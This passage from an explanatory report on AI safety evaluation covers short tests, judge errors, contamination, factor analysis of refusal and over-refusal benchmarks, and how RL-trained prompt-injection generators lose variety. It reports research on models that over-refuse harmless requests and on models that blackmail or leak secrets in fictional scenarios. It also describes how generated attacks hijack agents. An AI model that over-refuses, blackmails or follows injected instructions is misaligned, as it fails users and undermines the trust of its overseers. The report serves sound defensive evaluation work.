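Quotas are easier to apply. The evaluator sets a minimum number of items for each category and picks the most informative ones within it, keeping some even if all the items in that category are unanimous. The difficulty bands that Spagliardi and colleagues tried are a kind of quota. At the test lengths in the earlier comparison, they changed the rank correlation by between −0.06 and +0.09, depending on the benchmark. Quotas for harm categories might have a similarly small effect on accuracy, but the results for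 difficulty bands alone are not enough to establish that.

Small quotas work best for detecting a category that a model fails completely. If model B failed only five of the 20 blackmail items, one random item from the category would reveal a failure 25% of the time, and three would reveal one 60% of the time.

Measuring the failure rate in a category takes many more items. In a 25-item test with five items in each of five categories, a model that passes all five items in a category could still have a failure rate of up to 45% in that category, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 independent items per category.

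### Mistakes by the judge

Judge errors can make an item look more or less informative than it is. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the slope of the item's curve at its midpoint falls by 20%, and the item's Fisher information there falls by 36%. Selection will then tend to avoid the item, as adaptive tests avoided mislabelled MMLU questions.

Errors that depend on the model are more dangerous. Suppose a judge recognises refusals by certain phrases, and on one item the safest models in the calibration happen to use those phrases while the other models refuse in different words. The judge will mark only the first group safe, so the item will seem to separate safe models from unsafe ones very sharply, although every model refused. With few models, even random errors can produce the same pattern, and a rule that searches thousands of items for the highest discrimination will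 tend to select the affected items.

The scoring in both safety studies makes such errors possible. Spagliardi and colleagues place their cut-off between the judge's top two grades, so a small difference in grading can decide whether a response passes or fails. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, a text-matching program scored responses to AdvBench and Health-ORSC (a set of health questions). The contextual harm test takes its items from these two benchmarks, so it may partly measure how models phrase their refusals. Neither study's main analysis rescores the selected items with a second judge.

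A wrong verdict also matters more in a short test. In the adaptive example above, the first verdict alone determined which item came next. On a 1,000-item benchmark, one wrong verdict changes the failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

However, a short list takes much less work to check. The HarmBench calibration involved 30,800 verdicts, but only 1,309 of them concern any given list of 17 items. A second judge could rescore all 1,309, and people could read the responses the judges disagree on. The evaluator could then replace any item whose discrimination depends on the judge.

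### Test items in the training data

A short public list is easier to train on than a long benchmark, whether deliberately or by accident. Removing exact copies from the training data is not enough to prevent this. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) showed this for tests of reasoning and programming in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that differ in wording from a test item but would teach a model to solve it.

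Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They covered a 1% sample of the general text and all the data from later training stages. They used embeddings to find the closest matches to each test item, and a language model judged which were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, which contains short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which contains competition problems. Standard methods for removing test items from training data, all applied together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

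They then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half it had not seen. Its accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but it was near chance there, so this is weak evidence that the training taught it nothing more general.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of duplication, with four duplicates of each item in the first half included among 10,000 training examples. All three models they trained were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other half than when trained without duplicates. They estimated this amount from MBPP, which had the most widespread duplication of the benchmarks they searched, so it may be too high for other benchmarks.

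Rewritten versions barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one kind of rewrite lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Rewritten MBPP problems also improved results on another programming benchmark, which suggests that the model learned something more general.

If training on a short public safety test improves a model mainly on the test's own items, the test will make the model look better than the full benchmark would. For example, training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 17 points on those problems and by only 2 on the rest. If the improvement spreads through the whole benchmark, as it did with MuSR, the short test will still reproduce the full score, but both scores may overstate how well the model handles other material, and comparing the short test with the rest of the benchmark would not reveal this.

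The study did not test refusals, where the implications are less clear. A model that learns to refuse reworded versions of a harmful request has become safer on that request, which is often what developers want. A problem arises if evaluators assume that the improvement extends to other harms. A short list also requires fewer training examples. At four per item, a 25-item list requires 100 examples, while the 400 items in HarmBench require 1,600.

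Adaptive tests spread exposure over more items, but unevenly. Every model gets the same first item unless the test starts with a random one.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that developers keep refreshing, or that draw items at random from a growing pool. A safety evaluator could also rotate items and keep the unused ones private, including spare items for the fixed severe set. Rotating items within one old benchmark won't help if training has already raised scores on all of it, so the pool also needs requests from new sources. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a related control benchmark alongside the main one, because a gain on the main benchmark alone suggests that the model has learned the test.

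New items have no difficulty or discrimination estimates until a range of models has been tested on them, so each rotation requires some recalibration. The evaluator can keep some old items in each new list to put the results on the same scale, but these items are the most likely to be exposed and eventually need replacing too.

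## Do different safety benchmarks measure different things?

Researchers compared eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that the benchmarks measure at least two different things, and perhaps three. Some overlap heavily because they all reward refusing harmful requests. Averaging the benchmarks gives refusal extra weight, just as repeated prompts in a collection give one request extra weight. This matters most to someone who ranks models by a combined safety score.

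### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden traits, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests. With a single factor, model *m*'s standardised score on benchmark *j* is

$$z_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + e_{mj}$$

Here $f_m$ is the model's position on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores follow the factor), and $e_{mj}$ is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain. If the unexplained parts of two benchmarks' scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

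HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusals of harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful. If their loadings on a single factor were 0.95, 0.94 and −0.76, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would have a correlation of 0.89 with each other and about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. The actual correlations are close to these. The first is 0.89, as reported earlier, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found −0.67 and −0.77 for the other two pairs.

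The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. For these three benchmarks, the shares would be 90%, 88% and 58%, an average of 79%, so one factor would describe them well. Adding benchmarks with loadings near zero would lower the average, and the evaluator might then need a second factor.

### Two or three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their ability estimates for 134 models on each of the eight benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%.

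More factors nearly always explain more variance, so the increase to 77% does not by itself justify a third factor. On a common measure of fit, two factors scored 0.88, below the usual minimum of 0.95, and three scored 0.97. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data of the same size, kept three factors in one version and two in another.

They also fitted statistical models with one to four abilities directly to the item responses. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for held-out models. A third gave a further gain about half as large, and a fourth added little. The two-ability model had the best BIC, which penalises extra parameters. They conclude firmly only that there are at least two factors, but use three to describe the results.

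| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier |
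| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | text matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | appropriate handling of health questions | text matching |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the factor names to summarize which benchmarks group together, and they warn that the factors are not necessarily validated concepts. "Truthfulness" is an odd name for a factor that includes Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It is also surprising that AdvBench groups with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench, since some of HarmBench's requests were modelled on AdvBench.

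The evidence for these two smaller factors is weak, because each depends mainly on one moderate correlation, 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The groups also overlap. Contextual harm correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), but TruthfulQA and AHB correlate at −0.56, so models that refuse more on AHB tend to do worse on TruthfulQA.

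### Similar subject or similar scoring?

The groups largely follow the last column of the table, so some of the correlations may come from the scoring method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found evidence of such an effect in a larger set of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. They then tried to predict how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. Sharing a format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with a language-model judge) had about twice as much effect as sharing a concept. When they grouped formats only by whether they used a language-model judge, sharing a concept no longer had a positive effect.

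One of the refusal tests, a multiple-choice version of SGBench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text refusal tests. Choosing from a list is a different task from writing a reply, so this grouping isn't necessarily a scoring error.

A researcher could test how much scoring contributed to the contextual harm factor by rescoring the stored AdvBench responses with a language-model judge. This would take about 70,000 verdicts but no new responses. If AdvBench then joined the refusal group, the third factor would probably be an artefact of scoring. Scoring cannot explain all the differences between benchmarks, though, since OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench both use language-model judges and still rank models in nearly opposite orders.

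Benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things. Desai and colleagues found that correlations between benchmarks sharing the label refusal, bias or safety detection were often close to zero or negative. They do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly designed, because the labels are broad and safety concepts may have several parts.

Prompts within one refusal benchmark seem to have more in common. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dominant factor in MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in several languages, and concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. The same pattern could arise without a shared mechanism if developers who train heavily against one harm also train heavily against the others. In that case, a model from a developer with different priorities might not fit the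 pattern.

Tests of agents, which are models that can use tools, agree much less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of past agent behaviour are unsafe. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between these benchmarks was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but correctly classified only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to low capability, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

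AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a test of harmful compliance in ordinary chat, which used StrongREJECT prompts with jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Models that comply with more harmful requests in chat may therefore also comply with more of them in agent tasks.

Small samples of models can also produce spurious correlations. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

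### Safety scores that follow general capability

The eight-benchmark analysis included no tests of general capability, so it cannot show how closely safety scores follow capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had measured this earlier in *Safetywashing*. They combined results on capability benchmarks into a single score, the component that explains most of the variation between models, and compared safety benchmarks with it. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, they report that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

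Their title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They recommend that safety research focus on measures that do not improve automatically as models get larger. They also caution that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, a benchmark that counts those mistakes can help someone choose a model. It is less useful for judging whether a new safety method works, unless the researcher compares models of similar capability.

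Later results vary by benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. One example is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The average correlation of its accuracy score was 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In some BBQ questions, the passage does not give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer these wrongly because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

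The relationship can also depend on which of a benchmark's scores the evaluator uses. In Wang, Han and colleagues' study, R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's usual headline score, F1, has a different problem, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

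### Averages that count refusal several times

Suppose a safety score is the plain average of four benchmarks. Three measure refusals of harmful requests, and the fourth measures answers to harmless ones. A developer retrains a model to be more cautious, with these invented results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, on each of three benchmarks | Harmless requests answered | Average of four benchmarks | Average of two behaviours |
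|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 82.5% | 85% |
| More cautious | 90% | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |

The cautious model has the higher average on the four benchmarks because refusal counts three times. If the evaluator combines the three refusal benchmarks into one average and gives each behaviour equal weight, the original model scores higher. Adding more refusal benchmarks to the plain average would favour the cautious model even more, even if nobody had decided that refusals should matter more.

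Weighting the two behaviours equally is also a choice. Factor analysis can show that three benchmarks measure much the same behaviour, but not how much that behaviour should matter. Refusals might reasonably get more weight in a service for children than in a tool for security researchers.

An average of opposing benchmarks is also harder to estimate from a short test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then estimated the models' ranking on that average from 25 adaptively chosen items, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, so that all three scores rose with strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96.

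The reversal makes sense for measuring how strict a model is. But a high score then means that the model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the score should not be used to choose the best model. For that purpose, reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately is clearer.

HELM Safety, the leaderboard that supplied some of the data for the shortened tests above, shows how a varied set of benchmarks can still favour one behaviour. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose its five benchmarks to cover six kinds of risk. Three (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team) score how harmful a model's responses are. The others are XSTest, which includes both safe and unsafe prompts, and BBQ. A plain average of the five would give at least three fifths of the weight to avoiding harmful responses, and part of the rest to reasoning.

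### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A newer composite makes the balance between refusals and helpfulness explicit. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with results for 56 models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it has five components:

- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks

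The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. It gives the refusal rate more weight because the harms it covers are severe and almost universally condemned. The harmful requests include those for help with cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Separating the two rates avoids the accidental triple counting in the example, but the ranking still depends on the weights. The more cautious model in the table gains ten points on refusals and loses twenty on harmless requests, so in an ordinary weighted mean it would overtake the original only if refusals had more than two thirds of the weight. Other kinds of mean would have a different break-even point, and a harmonic mean would give a score of zero to a model that refused everything.

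The five components probably overlap considerably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results place the hard version of OR-Bench at one end of the refusal factor, and AA-Safety-Adversarial directly tests refusals. Scale AI's FORTRESS covers both ends because it pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. None of this shows how strongly the components correlate in the index. Results for 56 models would be enough for a first estimate, although models from the same developer are not fully independent.

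Overlap between the components of an index is less of a problem if they cover different harms. Separate results for each type of harm would make the index easier to interpret, as they would for a single benchmark's total.

On the evidence above, the index mainly measures when models refuse, so someone who needs to know about truthfulness or behaviour with tools will need other benchmarks. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, and Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, so their scores can include refusals by a filter around the model. It runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, so comparisons between open and closed models need care.

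### Testing whether a new benchmark adds anything

A developer of a new benchmark can test how much of it is already covered by existing ones:

1. Run the new benchmark on models that already have scores on the existing benchmarks, including some tests of general capability.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the new score from the existing ones, and measure the share of variance it explains in models left out of the fit. Call this share $R^2$.
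3. Estimate how much of the new score's variance is noise.
4. See how much variance is left after subtracting both the explained part and the noise.

For step 3, the developer can split the new benchmark's items into two random halves and calculate the correlation *r* between the models' scores on them. The reliability of the full benchmark, meaning the share of its variance that is not noise, is approximately

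$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The share of variance that is new is the reliability minus $R^2$. Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.82, which gives a reliability of 0.90, and the existing benchmarks explain 60% of the variance. About 30% is then new. If the halves correlated at 0.48, the reliability would be 0.65 and 5% would be new. Without step 3, the developer would have claimed that 40% was new in both cases.

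When there are few models, it is essential to test the regression on models left out of the fit. With 20 models and eight unrelated predictors, a regression would by chance explain about 42% of the variance in the models used to fit it. Leaving out all of one developer's models at a time is safer, because they tend to resemble one another. Near-duplicate items should stay in the same half, or they will make the benchmark look more reliable than it is. Noise in the existing scores lowers $R^2$, which makes the new benchmark look more original than it is.

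Desai and colleagues use a related test on individual responses. For each pair of benchmarks, they hide a fifth of the responses and predict them twice, first assuming that each model has one ability across both benchmarks, then assuming that it has a separate ability for each. If the predictions are much better with separate abilities, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The improvement was about three times as large for pairs with one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark as for pairs with two refusal benchmarks.

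That result seems to conflict with the factor analysis, which puts refusal and over-refusal on the same factor. This is probably because a factor can have negative loadings, while a single ability on which higher is always better cannot represent two tests that reward opposite behaviour. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so a developer could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and repeat the analysis with fairly little effort.

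A benchmark can be worth running even when other benchmarks predict its scores well. HarmBench or SORRY-Bench alone would explain roughly half of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, because models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. But developers want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and an evaluator who predicted the over-refusal score from the refusal score would miss such models.

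### Why keep benchmarks that agree

With a correlation of 0.89, predicting models' SORRY-Bench abilities from their HarmBench abilities would still leave a typical error of 0.46 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 15 points, that error would be about seven points, which is enough to reorder many models.

Correlations between benchmarks can also change when training changes. If a developer trains a model on requests like those in HarmBench, the model's HarmBench score may rise while its SORRY-Bench score stays the same. SORRY-Bench can then serve as a control benchmark, as described earlier, but only if the evaluator has not dropped it as redundant.

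Evidence on how quickly such relationships change is limited. Desai and colleagues found the same broad patterns in 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Wang, Han and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When they added 19 more models, some of them newer, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that the relationship may not have changed.

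An evaluator can keep both benchmarks without double-counting by giving the pair the weight of one benchmark in any average. If running both in full costs too much, a random sample of prompts from the second will still show if its score is far from what was expected.

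## Do more attack prompts keep finding new kinds of failure?

Often they don't. Programs that learn to write attacks tend to settle on a few methods that work, and thousands of further successes may then reveal nothing new. An evaluator looking for new failures and a developer training a model to resist them both need to measure how varied a collection is and estimate what it has missed.

### Why a rewarded generator repeats itself

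Many recent attack generators are language models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. For each task, the generator writes a group of candidate attacks and tries them on the target model. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Training then uses each candidate's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the candidate's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

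Suppose a generator uses method A in 10% of its attacks and method B in the rest, and A succeeds twice as often. In a simplified version of training, each method's share of the next round's attacks equals its share of this round's successes. The odds of using A then double every round, so A's share reaches 78% after five rounds and 99% after ten. By then the generator rarely uses B, even though B still works.

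The reward does not encourage the generator to find more attack methods. When every candidate in a group succeeds, they all have an advantage of zero, whether the group uses one method or ten.

The variety rewards described earlier do not solve this, because they reward differences in wording rather than in method. *PIPETTE* compares two generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith relaxes its safeguard once enough attacks succeed. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their generator satisfied its variety reward by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text.

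### A larger collection and a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE*'s main experiment, the researchers ran both generators on 560 tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. They saved every successful prompt injection and trained a copy of the target model on each generator's collection. They then tested the trained models with three other attack programs, two of which could revise their attacks about 250 times per case.

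The table gives the share of 40 test cases in which the most successful of the three programs hijacked the model, meaning the model carried out the attacker's instruction. "Imitation" means training the model to copy what it did when no attack was present. The last column is for a third generator, which the researchers built themselves.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | *PIPETTE* generator |
|---|---|---|---|
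| **Qwen3-4B:** successes collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-8B:** successes collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Hijacked after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more successes than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on PISmith's successes gave a weaker defence in three of the four setups. The only large difference is 47.5% against 27.5%, which is 19 hijackings against 11 out of 40 cases. The other differences are one or two cases. Even the eight-case gap is slightly under two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. A pattern in three of four setups is also weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least three times in four tosses 31% of the time.

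The researchers deliberately chose 40 hard test cases, in which ready-made attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often ordinary tasks would go wrong.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, suggests that the larger collection added more copies of the same attacks rather than covering more kinds. But a collection with many successes can still be useful, since the researchers' own generator collected the most and gave the best defence in all four setups. It earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a method that its earlier successes do not explain. That reward may not account for the whole improvement, because the three generators also sampled attacks differently. RL-Hammer made about 32,000 attempts per model, PISmith 16,000 and the new generator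 18,000.

The researchers tested whether the generators were repeating methods by measuring how well each growing collection explained attacks from an outside source. A language model described how each successful attack worked, and an algorithm reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring components. Another language model then graded how fully those components explained each outside attack, from 0 to 1.

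RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stalled or fell early in training, while the new generator's score eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same models. The number of methods found cannot fall as a collection grows, so any decline must come from how the score is calculated. The measure always has 32 components, and frequent methods may displace rare ones. The researchers had not checked the grader against human judgements, and they do not claim that repetition fully explains the weaker defence.

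*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a similar result from another team. That team added generated attacks to its training data, but the attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### How much variety disappears during training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the loss of variety in attacks during training. In each of three runs, Tava alternated between training an attack generator and a defending model, rewarding the generator only for successful attacks. After each of its 24 updates, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests. Tava embedded these attacks and averaged the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between attacks for the same request. The first two rows of the table give this distance as a share of its value before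 training.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety remaining | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety remaining, attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Requests whose first attack succeeded, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Near-duplicates, before and after | 5%, 21% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 13% |
| Most common method's share of successes at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The generators lost nearly 40% of their variety while becoming far more successful. Part of the loss reflects the attacks growing longer during training, since longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training began. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was about 30%.

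In two runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 141% of its starting value after one update in one run and 166% after two updates in the other. An evaluator who checked only at those points would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

Average embedding distance fell by about the same amount in runs 1 and 3, but the runs ended with very different mixes of methods. One method accounted for 79% of the successes in run 1, while four methods accounted for between 17% and 32% each in run 3. A fall in average distance is therefore a poor guide to how many methods remain. The method labels are approximate, because a program assigned each success to the nearest of seven short descriptions, using the same embedding model as the distance measure.

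Tava had no comparison run with a different reward or an unchanging defender, so the experiment cannot show what caused the loss. The decision to stop was partly about budget and came after variety had clearly fallen in all three runs, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are. AdvBench is so repetitive that some of the 26 test requests were probably rewordings of training requests.

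### What OpenAI reports for GPT-Red

OpenAI reports a better result for a much larger generator. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to attack many defending models while those models learned to resist it. According to the paper, the model's attempts are very diverse, even on the same task. This judgement comes from reading the attacks, and the paper gives no diversity score to compare with Tava's.

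Wallace and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between models. They trained an early version of their attack generator against nine fixed defender models, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed on the other models, which the researchers take as evidence that the generator had learned strategies specific to each target.

Such a test measures variety by its effects, much as columns of a response matrix do, so a change in capitalization that affects no model would not count. An attack may fail on another model by chance, so a fair comparison requires repeating it on the original target. The test also doesn't count methods, since two wordings of one method could work on different models.

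The findings conflict less than they seem to. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, generators trained against a single defender often settled into a narrow class of strategies. Tava and the *PIPETTE* experiment also used a single defender in each run. Training against several models with different weaknesses may preserve variety because no single method works on all of them.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. After the researchers corrected one scoring error, the results showed that the model had resisted every attack in a set written by human competitors. This suggests that training on generated attacks can teach a model to resist other attacks too. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the variety of the generated attacks, because OpenAI did not train another copy of the model on an equally large but less varied collection.

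### Distance, effective number and coverage

Researchers measure variety in three main ways. Mean embedding distance is the average over all pairs of attacks, as in Tava's study. Technique coverage is the number of methods on a fixed list that appear at least once. The Vendi score estimates how many completely different items would be as varied as the collection. For *k* attacks, it starts with the table of cosine similarities between every pair, divided by *k*. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of that table (numbers that summarise its structure), then

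$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the embeddings are identical and *k* if every pair has a similarity of zero.

The three measures can rank the same collections differently. Each invented collection below contains ten successful attacks.

| Collection | Mean distance | Vendi score | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewordings of one technique, every pair with similarity 0.6 | 0.40 | 4.2 | 1 |
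| Five exact copies each of two techniques, with similarity 0.28 between techniques | 0.40 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Two exact copies each of five techniques, with similarity 0.6 between techniques | 0.36 | 2.9 | 5 |

The ten rewordings have the highest Vendi score and tie for the highest mean distance, although they all use the same technique. A generator rewarded for distance could produce them by padding one attack with different irrelevant text. The Vendi score detects the exact copies in the second collection, which mean distance misses, but it still counts rewordings as partly new.

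The same disagreement appears in real data. Damianakis and Psounis tested their generator, AutoPI, and three others on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. They sorted the successful attacks using a list of 34 techniques and compared random samples of 98 successes from each generator. Before computing the embeddings, they replaced the attacker's goal with a placeholder so that different goals would not count as variety. In one setup, AutoPI tried every technique on the list, and in the other it repeatedly rewrote one starting attack.

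| Generator | Mean distance | Vendi score | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 0.47 | 9.7 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 0.45 | 9.7 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 0.26 | 3.4 | 18.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 0.32 | 5.9 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 0.41 | 8.0 | 14.9 |

Rewriting one attack gives a much higher distance and Vendi score than AutoDojo but covers four fewer techniques. The ranking on these two embedding measures also depends on the embedding model. With a different model, PIMiner came first on both.

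Technique coverage is harder to inflate by rewording, but it has other biases. It favours AutoPI, which works through the same list the researchers use for scoring. It also favours generators that combine several techniques in one attack, especially in small samples. Coverage grows with the number of successes, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size, as this one has.

Coverage is usually the most useful of the three for discovery, as long as the list suits the question. An embedding measure is a helpful second check because it can reveal variety that the list has no category for. A developer collecting training data should also check how often each technique appears, because a collection could cover all 34 techniques and still have 95% of its examples in one.

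### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the number of attempts or successes. It usually rises quickly, then flattens as new attacks belong to types already found. When AutoPI worked through its list, it found 24 techniques by the 100th attempt per task and 31 by the 529th. When it rewrote one starting attack, it found 20 by the 100th attempt and no more after that.

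A curve can flatten because the search has stopped producing new kinds of attack, even though the model still has other weaknesses. Within 529 attempts, rewriting one attack broke 67% of the tasks, while working through the list of techniques broke 43%. An evaluator who only rewrote one attack would have seen the curve stop at 20 techniques. AutoPI found 31 by working through the list, and the other generators found the remaining three.

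### Estimating how many types remain unseen

As the count of failure types levels off, statisticians can estimate how many types remain unseen from the number that have appeared only once or twice. If many types have appeared only once, others probably have not appeared at all.

Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 successful attacks into 60 types. Twelve of the types have one success each, and eight have two. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next success will be of a new type is

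$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and *n* is the number of successes. To see why, imagine shuffling the 1,000 successes into a random order. The last one is new to the evaluator only if its type appears nowhere else, and 12 of the 1,000 meet that condition.

The statistician Anne Chao devised a related estimate of the total number of types. With $S$ types seen so far and $f_2$ of them seen twice, it is

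$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 60 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 8} = 69$$

So at least nine types probably remain unseen. The formula comes from comparing how many types should appear zero, one and two times. If a type is expected to appear λ times, the Poisson distribution gives these probabilities as $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$. Adding each over all types gives the expected numbers $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that

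$$2f_0f_2 \ge f_1^2$$

Dividing by $2f_2$ gives the minimum for $f_0$, the number of unseen types. The two sides are equal only if all types are equally common. In practice some are much rarer than others, so the true total is probably higher than 69. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If only four of the 60 types had appeared exactly twice, the estimate would be 78.

If there are nine unseen types and they share the 1.2% chance equally, each has a 0.13% chance of being the next success, and another 1,000 successes would reveal about seven of them. If some types are much rarer than others, the last few could take far longer to find.

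Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species they have not yet observed. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied them to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The paper treats fuzzing as a search for species, where a species might be a part of the program's code that some input reaches. The estimates can help a tester decide whether to continue when new discoveries become rare.

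### What breaks the estimates

Both estimates assume that successes are independent draws from a source that does not change, which is false when attackers learn. A generator that has converged on one method produces few failure types that appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new type falls towards zero. That estimate may be right about the generator's next success, but it doesn't measure what another attacker could find.

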